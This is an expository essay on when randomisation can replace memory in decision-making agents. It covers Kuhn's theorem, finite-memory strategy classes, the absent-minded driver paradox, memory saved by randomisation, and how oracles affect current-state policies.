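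The agent's knowledge of $u$ depends on the source. Neely's robot sees the current vector but can't know the next one, so all it can plan for the next tick is a function from possible vectors to actions. A robot with a generator could run the program ahead and list all its future pushes. One with a remembered coin knows them as soon as it has tossed. (Whether anybody else can know them matters when someone is trying to predict the agent.)

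Sometimes the agent doesn't see $u$ even at the moment of acting. Suppose a worn motor turns a command to push left into a push on the right door one time in ten. It is better to count the command as the action and the motor's noise as part of the transition rule, as with the sticky doors. A modeller could instead put the noise into the state and write the push as a function of the enlarged state, but then the standard theorems wouldn't apply, because they assume that the agent observes the state before it acts.

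If the laws of nature are deterministic, a complete enough description of the noise circuit would determine its next output, and the robot's action would then be a function of that detailed world state. Calling the circuit random partly means that the model leaves those details out.

### Two pushes and a forgetful robot

Suppose the robot in the locked hall makes just two pushes. It knows which push it is making, but at the second it can't remember what it did at the first.

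With *one-off randomisation*, an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the plans "left, left" and "right, right". Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*. With *step-by-step randomisation*, or a *behavioural strategy*, the agent makes a separate draw for each push, choosing left with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second.

| | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
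| One-off | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Step-by-step | $pq$ | $p(1-q)$ | $(1-p)q$ | $(1-p)(1-q)$ |

No choice of $p$ and $q$ makes the rows equal. LR has probability zero only if $p = 0$, which rules out LL, or $q = 1$, which rules out RR. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) uses an example with the same four probabilities. With $p = q = 1/2$, the two methods give each individual push the same probabilities and differ only in how the pushes are correlated.

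If the robot can remember its first push, the difference disappears, because it can toss a coin to choose the first push and then always repeat that push.

### Kuhn's theorem

A player has *perfect recall* if, at each decision, it remembers everything it knew and chose at its earlier decisions. Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, each of its mixed strategies has a behavioural strategy that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do.

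Foo and Schipper (2025) write in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks state only that, in a game with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy. They add that Kuhn also proved the converse, that a game must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves this converse in a more general setting that includes Kuhn's finite games as a special case.

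Let $p$ be the mixed strategy's distribution over plans. After a history $h$, the equivalent behavioural strategy chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\sigma(a \mid h) = \frac{p(\text{plans that fit } h \text{ and choose } a \text{ next})}{p(\text{plans that fit } h)}.$$

For example, in *Game Theory*, a player chooses between $a$ and $b$, and after $b$ may get to choose between $e$ and $f$. The plans $(a,e)$, $(a,f)$, $(b,e)$ and $(b,f)$ have probabilities 1/12, 4/12, 2/12 and 5/12. The behavioural strategy therefore chooses $a$ with probability 1/12 + 4/12 = 5/12. After $b$, only the last two plans are still possible, so the strategy chooses $e$ with probability 2/(2+5) = 2/7.

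The behavioural strategy takes two numbers to write down, and the mixed strategy takes three. The difference grows quickly with the number of choices. A player with one two-way choice and three three-way choices has 54 plans, so a mixed strategy takes 53 numbers, while a behavioural strategy takes 7.

Derman and Strauch's replacement policy uses a similar fraction, but it depends only on the current state and the time. Kuhn's fraction depends on the whole history, so it also preserves the connections between ticks. To use it, the agent needs memory, because it has to know which plans its past actions have ruled out.

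The forgetful robot can carry out "right, right" because the chosen plan stays in force for the second push, which makes the plan internal state. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994), a Virginia Tech dissertation, shows that without perfect recall a strategy can contain information that the game's description of the player's knowledge leaves out. Here, a robot that knows its plan is "right, right" can work out what it did at the first push, although under the rules of the game it has forgotten.

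An agent can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all its random draws in advance and writing down the results. This fails for the absent-minded driver, who can't tell a later decision from an earlier one. Ten fair pushes give $2^{10} = 1024$ equally likely plans. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) points out that there are uncountably many plans if the run never ends. Infinitely many of them need infinite memory. In the locked hall, a deterministic machine with finitely many states must eventually repeat a cycle of pushes, but a random sequence almost never does.

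One-off randomisation also assumes that the agent can list its plans at the start. Foo and Schipper study players who are unaware of some of the available actions and may discover them during play. Such a player can choose at random beforehand only among the partial strategies it can conceive of. Foo and Schipper prove that each of these mixed strategies still has an equivalent behavioural one, provided that players have perfect recall and don't invent past events to explain how they got where they are. The converse also requires the strong condition that a player's awareness stays constant along each path of play.

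With bounded memory, the two kinds of strategy can earn different scores. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) turns a mixed strategy into a behavioural one by drawing afresh in each state with the same probabilities. The two have the same effect in a repeated game between agents without memory, but they may not if the game moves between states or the opponents have memory. Suppose a guard always blocks whichever door the robot pushed last, and the robot scores a point for each push on an unblocked door. A robot that remembers one coin flip never scores after the first tick, while one that draws afresh from its noise circuit each tick scores half of the time.

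### Six classes of finite-memory strategy

Kuhn's theorem puts no limit on memory. To study what happens under a limit, Main and Randour classify Mealy machines by where they use chance. A machine may randomise its initial memory state, its action given the memory state and the world state, or its next memory state. Each class has a three-letter label covering initialisation, outputs and updates in that order, with D for deterministic and R for randomised.

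| Class | What is random | Example in the locked hall |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | nothing | generator started at 1 |
| RDD | initial memory | remembered coin, or generator with a random seed |
| DRD | actions | noise circuit |
| RRD | initial memory and actions | a robot that may or may not be tossing coins |
| DDR | memory updates | a robot that pushes left once and then draws each later push one tick early |
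| RRR | everything | any of these |

One class includes another if, for every machine in the smaller class, some machine in the larger class gives the same probabilities of whole runs against every opponent. Main and Randour prove that

$$\text{DDD} \subset \text{RDD} \subset \text{DRD} \subset \text{RRD} \subset \text{RRR}, \qquad \text{DDD} \subset \text{DDR} \subset \text{RRR}.$$

All of these inclusions are strict, and DDR neither contains nor is contained in RDD, DRD or RRD. The remaining two combinations, DRR and RDR, are exactly as powerful as RRR. All the separating examples use the locked hall, a world with one state and two actions.

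RDD is the finite-memory version of mixed strategies and DRD is the finite-memory version of behavioural strategies, so with finite memory only half of Kuhn's equivalence holds. An RDD machine cannot reproduce the behaviour of the noise circuit, for example. It makes one random choice among $n$ initial memory states, so it can produce at most $n$ infinite sequences of pushes, and at least one of them has probability $1/n$ or more. Under the noise circuit, each individual infinite sequence has probability zero.

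An agent that randomises step by step can imitate one that randomises once at the start, but it may need far more memory. Main and Randour prove this with a number-guessing game. The agent thinks of a number from 1 to $n$, and the opponent asks about one number at a time, or asks the agent to reveal it. With one-off randomisation, the agent needs $n$ memory states to store its number. An agent that randomises step by step doesn't choose a number in advance. It says "no" with the right probability each time and has to remember every number it has ruled out, which takes at least $2^n - 1$ memory states. For $n = 20$, that is 1,048,575 states instead of 20.

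The separation between RRD and DRD uses a robot with two memory states. In "tossing", it pushes each door with probability 1/2. In "settled", it always pushes left. It starts in either state with probability 1/2 and never changes. A tossing robot begins with $k$ left pushes with probability $2^{-k}$, and a settled one does so for certain. After $k$ left pushes and no right ones, the probability that the robot is tossing is therefore

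$$\frac{2^{-k}}{2^{-k} + 1} = \frac{1}{2^k + 1},$$

and the probability that it pushes right next is half of this: 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. This never reaches zero. Yet the probability that the robot never pushes right at all is 1/2, because it may be settled.

No DRD machine can do both. Its initial memory state and updates are deterministic, so a given history always leads to the same memory state. If the machine always has some chance of pushing right, that chance has a minimum $\varepsilon > 0$, because there are only finitely many memory states. The probability of $k$ left pushes in a row is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the machine eventually pushes right with probability 1.

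A DDR machine always makes the same first push, so it can't imitate the remembered coin. But it can do things that no RRD machine can. One example is a robot that pushes left once and then decides at random whether to be tossing or settled. If it ever pushes right, it starts again with a left push and a new random decision. An RRD machine chooses its hidden state at random only at the start. Each right push rules out at least one of the possibilities, and deterministic updates can't create new ones, so after finitely many restarts it has none left to rule out.

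RRR can do without its random initialisation if it has one extra memory state, because the machine can make the missing draw during its first output and update. It can do without random outputs by drawing the next action early and storing it. In the example above, the robot draws a row of the table of values of $u$ one tick ahead and keeps it in memory. In general, a robot with three rooms and three commands needs at most seven rows per original memory state, and the example needed four.

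These results assume that the agent can see its own actions. With that assumption, they also hold for agents that see only part of the world state and for games with more players.

The classification compares probabilities of whole runs, so an agent may need less than it suggests if only expected payoffs matter. Main and Randour (2025) prove that if a single agent has $d$ payoffs, each with a finite expectation under every strategy, it can match all the expected payoffs of any strategy by choosing randomly, once at the start, among at most $d+1$ deterministic strategies. For example, a commuter during a train strike wants to arrive within 40 minutes with probability above 90%, and to take less than 27 minutes on average. No deterministic strategy achieves both, but a suitable random choice between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does.

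Counting memory states can also make a simple program look complex. The generator counts as a 16-state machine, and a generator that stores a 64-bit number would have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ states, yet either program fits on one line. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that the usual idea of a simple strategy comes partly from representing strategies as Mealy machines, and lists programs, decision trees and neural networks among the alternatives.

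### Telling the sources apart from a record

Suppose an observer has a record of the robot's pushes in the locked hall and can restart the robot. Ten pushes on the same door would be strong evidence against the noise circuit, which produces ten identical pushes with probability 1/512. These pushes would not distinguish a remembered coin from a robot that always pushes that door. To tell those two apart, the observer needs several runs. With the remembered coin, the door should differ between two runs about half of the time.

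If the generator starts from 1 whenever the robot restarts, two runs are enough to distinguish it from the noise circuit. The generator will produce the same pushes in both runs, while two runs of the noise circuit have about a one in a million chance of matching on all of their first 20 pushes. This test fails if the robot gets a new seed for each run.

The observer can then look for structure within a run. The reversal after eight pushes would reveal the generator, and so would the repetition after 16. Counting the pushes on each door won't help, because this generator pushes each door exactly eight times in every 16 ticks. An observer who knows the program can work out $x$ from five pushes and predict the rest of the run, because every value of $x$ gives a different sequence for the next five pushes. The observer should choose the test before looking at the record, since every record contains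 some pattern and all sequences of 20 pushes are equally improbable under a fair source.

A good generator has far more seeds. If its seed has $b$ bits, a record of $n$ pushes from the noise circuit fits at least one seed with probability at most $2^{b-n}$. For a 128-bit seed, 148 pushes would be enough in principle to tell the generator from the circuit with an error probability of about one in a million. But the observer would have to try up to $2^{128}$ seeds, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second.

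Faster tests exploit regularities in the program, such as the reversal above. Cryptographers design generators to have no regularities that a feasible computation could exploit, but the security of these designs depends on unproven conjectures. An observer who doesn't know the program has a worse problem, because a deterministic machine could have produced any finite record, even if only by storing it.

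An examiner with access to the robot's insides could tell much more easily whether it uses a noise circuit or a generator. If the examiner copies the whole robot in the middle of a run, the two robots will soon push different doors if they use noise circuits. With a generator, they will push the same doors for as long as they run, however good the generator is, because the copy includes the current value of $x$.

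## When randomness replaces memory, and when both are needed

An agent that can't remember how far it has got in a task can sometimes do better by acting at random, though this often helps much less than remembering would.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the second exit off the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two junctions look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

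Piccione and Rubinstein call this condition *absentmindedness*, meaning that the agent can't tell apart two decisions in the same run. A deterministic rule has to give the same action at both junctions. Always exiting scores 0 and always driving on scores 1, so no deterministic rule gets the driver home.

Suppose he instead drives on with probability $p$, with a fresh draw at each junction. He takes the first exit with probability $1-p$, gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$. His expected payoff is

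$$0(1-p) + 4p(1-p) + 1p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The derivative, $4 - 6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the payoff is 4/3. A fair coin gives 1.25, and a driver who remembers gets 4. The best deterministic rule without memory gets 1, so randomness adds 1/3 of a point and memory adds 3.

The driver does worse on longer roads. If home is the 17th exit and only getting home counts, his best strategy is to drive on with probability 16/17 at each junction, which gets him home about 2.2% of the time.

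The driver has to randomise afresh at each exit. If he tosses a single coin in the bar to choose between "always exit" and "always drive on", his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1, so it can't exceed the 1 he gets by driving on to the motel. One-off randomisation never helps an agent who only wants to maximise expected payoff, whatever the agent forgets.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at each step can help only an absent-minded agent, a result they credit to Isbell (1957). If a decision comes up at most once in a run, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of its actions, so the best action is as good as any mixture, as in an ordinary decision process. The driver must continue twice, each time with probability $p$, to reach the motel, so the expected payoff includes a $p^2$ term and peaks at a value of $p$ between 0 and 1. Conversely, wherever an agent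 is absent-minded, some choice of payoffs makes randomising strictly better, such as one that rewards only runs in which the agent acts differently at two decisions it can't tell apart.

### The choice at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan. Suppose he plans to drive on at every junction. When he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 on average and driving on is worth 1. He now wants to exit, although he always knew that he would reach a junction and his preferences haven't changed. But if he exits at every junction he reaches, he must be at the first one now, where exiting gives the worst outcome.

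The conflict persists if he randomises. With $p = 2/3$, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, a fraction $1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6$ of the junctions he reaches are first junctions. Suppose he believes this and considers a new probability $q$ of driving on for the rest of the trip. His expected payoff is

$$0.6\,(4q - 3q^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3q),$$

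which is 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3 but 1.8 if he switches to 1/3. The only plan that survives this kind of review is to drive on with probability 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than a fair coin.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and at the junction do differ, but that there is no paradox. At a junction, the driver chooses only what to do there. He can't also choose what he does at the other junction, so he should take that as given. If he drives on there with probability 2/3, his options are worth

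- exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6;
- drive on: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

He is indifferent between exiting and driving on, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other plan has this property. If he drives on at the other junction with probability $r$, exiting is worth $4r/(1+r)$ and driving on is worth $(4-2r)/(1+r)$, and these are equal only when $r = 2/3$. If $r$ is lower, he should drive on for certain, and if it is higher, he should exit for certain.

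The reply depends on the figure 0.6. In the bar he knew that he would reach the first junction first, but when he gets there he is no longer sure which junction he is at, although he has learned nothing. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept this and say that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider dividing the probability of each trip equally among the junctions on it. The first junction then has probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Driving on is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the conflict returns.

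Counting that way can lead a traveller to accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a trip has one stop or two, and the traveller can't tell the stops apart. The equal division gives a one-stop trip probability 1/2 at every stop, so at each stop he will accept a bet that pays $1.10 on a one-stop trip and costs $1 otherwise. On a two-stop trip he loses the bet twice, so he wins $1.10 half of the time and loses $2 the other half.

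The reply also assumes that changing his mind at this junction tells him nothing about what he will do at the other one, which is more doubtful, since the same man in the same condition will be deciding there. Piccione and Rubinstein find some appeal in both ways of reasoning and don't think either is universally valid. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues instead that the problem lies in the model, and that decision problems should be formulated so that an agent never confuses two decisions on the same path. None of this changes the best plan to choose in the bar, which is 2/3 if the driver can commit himself to it.

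Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes the one-junction test, but worse plans can pass too. Suppose an absent-minded robot makes two pushes and earns 2 points if both are to the right, 1 if both are to the left, and nothing otherwise. "Always left" passes because changing a single push would reduce the robot's score from 1 to 0.

With many forgotten decisions, the expected payoff is a polynomial in many probabilities and may have many local peaks. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that finding the best plan is NP-hard. Plans that pass the one-junction test correspond to points that satisfy the first-order conditions of calculus. Finding such a point is complete for CLS, a class of problems that can be solved by repeated small improvements, though perhaps not quickly. Berker, Tewolde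 and colleagues (2025) find in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that there is no general limit on how much a player would gain by regaining perfect recall.

### A coin for an agent that can't see the state

Any agent without a clock or memory is absentminded if it gets the same observation twice. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a small example with two states that look identical. The agent has two buttons. In one state, button A gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, where button B gives a reward of $R$ and moves it back. The wrong button gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the state unchanged.

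With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of $\beta = 0.9$, the totals are as follows.

| Policy | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | 1 at every tick | 10 |
| Alternates, starting with the wrong button | −1, then 1 forever | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin at every tick | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always presses the same button, starting with a success | 1, then −1 forever | −8 |

The coin beats the better of the two deterministic memoryless policies by

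$$\frac{R\,(2\beta - 1)}{1 - \beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is above 1/2, raising $R$ can make this gap arbitrarily large. In this sense, a randomised memoryless policy can be "arbitrarily better" than every deterministic one. The sense is rather weak, since changing the unit of reward would enlarge the gap between any two unequal policies. The more informative result is that flipping a coin breaks even where any fixed choice loses nearly all the time. Raising $R$ can also make flipping a coin arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state.

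One bit of memory or a clock is enough for an agent to alternate between actions. With a clock, the agent never faces the same decision twice in a run, so by Isbell's result some deterministic rule does at least as well as any randomized rule over any finite number of ticks.

Singh and colleagues also found that sometimes no memoryless policy is best for every observation. In another of their examples, picking a certain action more often raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another, so the designer has to decide how to weigh the two.

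### One bit and a rare event

Randomness can also make a small memory much more useful. Suppose an agent watches a long series of independent observations and keeps guessing which of two hypotheses is true. Each observation updates the agent's memory, which has $m$ states and determines the guess. The score is the long-run fraction of wrong guesses.

Hellman and Cover (1971) prove in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for every $m$ and every $\delta > 0$ there is a problem in which every deterministic machine with $m$ states has an error of at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - \delta$, while the best randomised machine with two states has an error of at most $\delta$.

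For example, suppose an engine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. It has a light that flashes on average once in 10,000 ticks if the engine is faulty and once in 100 million if it is sound. The agent stores only its current guess. After a flash it guesses "faulty", and at each tick without a flash it switches to "sound" with probability one in a million. If the engine is faulty, a flash is 100 times as likely at each tick as a switch from "faulty" to "sound". If the engine is sound, the switch is 100 times as likely as a flash. In both cases the guess is wrong about 1% of the time.

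A deterministic agent with two memory states has to treat every dark tick alike. If a dark tick resets the guess to "sound", the agent forgets each flash immediately. If dark ticks don't change the guess, only flashes can, so the guess either stops changing or changes at every flash. If dark ticks reverse the guess, it is wrong half the time. All three rules give an error of about 1/2.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, had already found the lowest error that randomised machines with $m$ states can approach. When the hypotheses are equally likely, it is

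$$\frac{1}{\gamma^{(m-1)/2} + 1}.$$

Each observation has a ratio, its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and $\gamma$ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. For the light, $\gamma$ is about 10,000, so the limit for two states is 1/101. The rule above is close to this limit.

A year later, Hellman (1972) proved an apparently opposite result in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*. For any given problem, there is a number $b$ such that, for every $B$, the best deterministic machine with $B + b$ bits has a lower error than the best randomised machine with $B$ bits. Randomness therefore saves at most $b$ bits, which is a negligible fraction of a large memory.

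The results are compatible because Hellman and Cover fix the size of the memory and then look for a problem it can't handle, whereas Hellman fixes the problem and then lets the memory grow.

The number $b$ can be small. Suppose the agent has to tell a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 40% of the time. Hellman's deterministic machine is a counter that goes up after heads and down after tails, but stays put when a step would take it out of its range. The agent guesses based on which half of the range the counter is in. With an even number $m$ of states, its error is $1/(1.5^{m/2} + 1)$, while the limit for randomised machines is $1/(1.5^{m-1} + 1)$. A counter with twice as many states has an error below that limit, so one extra bit is enough here.

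For the engine, one could guess "faulty" whenever the light has flashed in the last 40,000 ticks. This has an average error of about 1% and takes about 40,000 states, or 16 bits instead of one. (Cleverer deterministic machines may need fewer.)

The saving also depends on where the random numbers come from. Hellman reports the objection that an ordinary computer has no natural source of random numbers and would need extra memory to produce them. In the engine example, a free-running deterministic generator needs at least a million states to signal as rarely as once in a million ticks, because its output repeats. That takes 20 bits, more than the counter of dark ticks needs. Hellman's deterministic machines set aside no memory for pseudo-random numbers, and he thinks setting some aside would be far from optimal.

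### Visiting both rooms forever

For some goals, randomness can fully replace memory. Suppose the robot is back in its three rooms, with doors that always open, and must keep visiting both side rooms forever. If it always uses the same command in the hall, it only ever visits one of them. With one bit of memory it can alternate, as in a similar example of Randour's. Without memory, it can toss a fair coin each time it is in the hall, and it will then visit both rooms infinitely often with probability 1.

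Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004), in *Trading memory for randomness*, prove two general results about goals of this kind, called *Muller objectives*, which depend only on which states the agent visits infinitely often. In a Markov decision process, where the agent faces chance but no opponent, every Muller objective has an optimal strategy that randomises and uses no memory. In a game against an opponent, a player who can win with probability 1 can do so by randomising without memory if the goal is *upward-closed*, meaning that visiting additional states infinitely often never turns a win into a loss. The goal of visiting both side rooms is upward-closed.

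Replacing the robot's bit of memory with a coin toss weakens the guarantee of success. The alternating robot always succeeds and visits each side room on every second trip. The coin-tossing robot could go left forever, although this has probability zero, and over any ten trips it misses one of the rooms with probability 1/512. A coin is therefore worse than a bit if the task has a deadline.

Against an opponent, randomness may not be able to replace memory when extra visits do harm. Suppose an operator flashes either a left lamp or a right lamp before each trip, and the lamp is off again by the time the robot chooses a door. The robot wins if the rooms it keeps visiting forever are exactly the ones whose lamps the operator keeps flashing forever. A robot with one bit of memory wins by entering the room whose lamp flashed last. A robot without memory can be beaten. If it gives both doors some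 chance, the operator can flash only the left lamp, and the robot will still keep entering the right room. If it always uses one door, the operator can keep flashing the other lamp. But if the operator chooses the lamp by tossing a fair coin before each trip, both lamps keep flashing forever, and a robot without memory can win by tossing a coin to choose its door.

Horn (2009), in *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree*, calculates the exact number of memory states that a randomising player may need for each Muller objective. Horn also shows that for every such objective, at least one of the two players can't save any memory by randomising.

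When a goal sets targets for several long-run averages, a player facing only chance can randomise and do without memory, according to *Perfect Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean Payoff Objectives*. A player with an opponent may need exponential memory even with randomisation. More recently, Dantam and Mayr proved a similar lower bound in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*. They showed that some objectives that need no memory in a decision process can require exponentially many memory states when there is an opponent, even with randomisation.

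### A snowball, a clock and one bit

Some games need both randomness and memory, and even unlimited amounts of one won't make up for the lack of the other. Suppose a child is hiding from an opponent who has one snowball. At each tick, the child hides or runs for home while the opponent waits or throws. If the child runs during a throw, the snowball hits and the child loses. If the child runs while the opponent waits, the child gets home. The child also gets home by hiding during a throw, because the opponent then has no snowball left. If the child hides and the opponent waits, they choose again at the next tick.

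An opponent who knows a deterministic plan can defeat it by throwing at the moment the child runs, or by waiting forever if the child never runs. If the child instead runs with probability 1% at each tick, a throw hits 1% of the time, and an opponent who never throws eventually lets the child through. The child therefore wins with probability at least 99% without using memory.

Now suppose that the opponent gets a new snowball each time the child gets home, and the child has to keep getting home forever. If the chance of running stays at 1%, an opponent who always throws will eventually hit the child. Using a clock to vary that chance doesn't solve the problem by itself. To survive constant throwing, the chances of running must shrink so fast that their sum over all ticks is finite. But then the child will run only finitely many times if the opponent just waits.

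The child can succeed with a coin, a clock and one bit. The clock divides time into phases. In the first phase the child runs with probability 0.5% at each tick until getting home once, then sets the bit and hides until the phase ends. The probability halves in each new phase. Each phase contains at most one dangerous throw, so the total risk is at most 1%. If the phases are long enough, the child also gets home infinitely often against an opponent who waits.

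*Strategy Complexity of Büchi Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024) proves that a player with a step counter and one bit of memory can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result in games of this type. In the game "Bad Match", neither finite memory alone nor a step counter alone gives any useful guarantee, even with randomisation.

### Machina's mother

In all these cases the agent randomises because of how the world responds. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina describes a mother who wants a coin toss for its own sake. She has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, and would rather give it to either child than to neither. But she strictly prefers tossing a fair coin to giving the treat directly to one of them.

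This conflicts with expected utility if the only outcomes are "Abigail gets it" and "Benjamin gets it". Both have the same utility $u$, so a toss that favours Abigail with probability $p$ is worth

$$p\,u + (1-p)\,u = u$$

whatever $p$ is. For the absent-minded driver, a peak in the middle came from passing two junctions. Here there is only one allocation to make, and the peak is in the mother's preferences.

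Suppose she tosses the coin and Abigail wins. The mother still has the treat and the children are as they were before, so if she acts on the world state alone, she will keep tossing and nobody will ever get the treat. Before the toss, Benjamin had her confirm that she prefers tossing to giving Abigail the treat, so he now demands another toss. She refuses because he has had his chance.

She is right to refuse if she wants the procedure to be fair. If she tossed again each time Benjamin lost, he would eventually get the treat with probability 1. She has to remember that she has tossed the coin, so that she stops after one toss, and who won, so that she can honour the result. She therefore needs three internal states (not tossed, Abigail won, Benjamin won), like the robot that tosses a coin before its run and then keeps to the result. She could instead leave the coin on the table and read the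 result there.

She needs this memory only because the toss and the gift are separate acts. If she could hand over the treat at random in one act, a randomised current-state policy would be enough, because the treat would be gone and the state would have changed.

A defender of expected utility can object that Machina has described the outcomes too thinly, because "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. Suppose an allocation is worth 1 after a fair toss and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, tossing is worth 1 and giving the treat without tossing is worth 0. Afterwards, giving it to the winner is worth 1, so the mother has no need to toss again. This is state enlargement applied to outcomes, and it makes her an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

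Machina replies that this rescue leaves the theory without content. If the description of an outcome can include any risks that came before it, expected utility can be made to fit any pattern of choice. He prefers to leave the outcomes as they are and reject the idea that the mother must treat what remains after the toss as a fresh problem. Benjamin has already borne the risk of losing, and she can care about that risk even though it is over.

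His complaint is fair against unlimited redescription, but as with enlarged states, a modeller who decides in advance what may enter the outcome still makes predictions. If only the fairness of the procedure may enter, the mother should be just as happy to draw straws, and she should object to a coin she knows is loaded. Even with the outcomes redescribed, she still has to remember the toss, because otherwise she can't tell whether giving Abigail the treat would be worth 1 or 0.

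## Which outside oracles break the assumption

An agent can also get memories, random numbers or advice by querying an *oracle*, a source outside the agent that produces answers by a process the agent doesn't carry out itself. A map, a caretaker on the telephone and a coin on a table can all be oracles. With some oracles, the agent's action is still a function of the world state.

### Turing's oracle

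The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the term "oracle" in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He added an oracle to an ordinary computing machine, which follows a fixed table of instructions. When the machine enters a certain configuration, the oracle determines whether a marked formula has a particular property and sends the machine into one of two configurations accordingly. The machine then returns to its table. Turing doesn't explain how the oracle works, beyond saying that it "cannot be a machine".

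Turing's oracle answers only one kind of question, which is whether a given function, of a simple computable kind, equals zero for infinitely many whole numbers. He puts the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in this form. Whether a program ever stops can also be put in this form, using a function that is 0 at $x$ if the program has stopped within $x$ steps and 1 otherwise. This function equals zero infinitely often exactly when the program stops.

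"Oracle AI" means something different, an AI system built only to answer questions. It is a machine, it can be wrong, and it may have memory or use random numbers, so we can't tell from the name whether an agent that consults it acts as a function of the world state.

### Does the world state fix the answer?

Let $q(s)$ be the question that the agent asks in state $s$, and let $O$ give the oracle's answer. The agent's action is then

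$$a_t = f(s_t, O(q(s_t))).$$

If the same question always gets the same answer, the right-hand side is a single function of $s_t$. A robot that looks up its route on a printed map therefore has a current-state policy. The answers don't have to be correct, so the map can be out of date. The robot can also ask several questions in a row, each depending on the earlier answers, because the state still determines the whole exchange.

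An oracle's answers can vary without breaking the assumption, as long as the world state varies with them. Suppose a porter behind the right door tells the robot whether that door is jammed. The robot may get different answers on two visits to the hall, but if the state includes the door's condition, it determines the answer, and the porter is simply another sensor. If the modeller leaves the jam out of the state, the robot can act differently in situations that the model represents as the same state.

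So the test for any oracle is whether the current world state fixes its answer to each question the agent might ask. (This assumes that the answer doesn't depend on what the agent is about to do.)

### A function that no program computes

Suppose a computer program is printed on a slip of paper in the hall. The robot uses a halting oracle to find out whether the program would eventually stop when given its own text as input. It goes left if the program would stop and right if it would run forever. Every program does one or the other, so the text on the slip determines the robot's action, and the robot passes the test.

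No program can compute this function for every possible slip. Suppose a program $C$ did, printing "left" or "right" for each text. A programmer could then write a program $D$ that runs $C$ on whatever text it receives, loops forever if $C$ prints "left", and stops if $C$ prints "right".

$C$ is wrong about $D$ when $D$ is given its own text. If $C$ prints "left" for $D$, $D$ runs forever, so the correct answer was "right". If $C$ prints "right", $D$ stops, so the correct answer was "left".

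The argument works only if there are infinitely many possible slips. With finitely many, some finite table lists the correct command for each, and a program can look it up. If there are only two possible slips, one of four short tables is correct, even if nobody can tell which. A thousand correct answers also don't prove that a source is a halting oracle, since it could be a table with a thousand entries.

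Being a function of the state and being computable are therefore independent properties. The robot with the slips chooses its actions by a function of the state that no program computes. The thermostat with hysteresis runs a trivial program, but its action isn't a function of the temperature.

Putting the oracle's answer into the state would make the action easy to compute. But the transition rule would then have to supply the right answer for each new slip, so no program could compute that rule.

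Having an oracle doesn't remove the limit either. Turing repeats the argument for machines that consult his oracle and shows that none of them can determine, for every such machine, whether it prints infinitely many digits. Similarly, if the programs on the slips can consult the robot's halting oracle, the robot needs a stronger oracle to predict whether they stop.

### Advisers with their own memory

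Suppose the robot has no memory of its own, but whenever it is in the hall it phones a caretaker and pushes the door he names. The caretaker alternates between the doors, so the robot gets different answers in the same room and fails the test. It behaves exactly like a robot that uses one bit of memory to alternate between them, except that the caretaker remembers the bit.

Adding the caretaker's memory to the state repairs the assumption, just as adding the robot's own memory would. The repair has to account for everything that changes the caretaker's answers. If a second robot telephones him between the first robot's calls, his memory changes without any action by the first robot, so the transition rule for the enlarged state must also cover the second robot's calls.

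The caretaker may also rely on outside information instead of memory. If he names the left door whenever the radio forecasts frost, the state should include the forecast.

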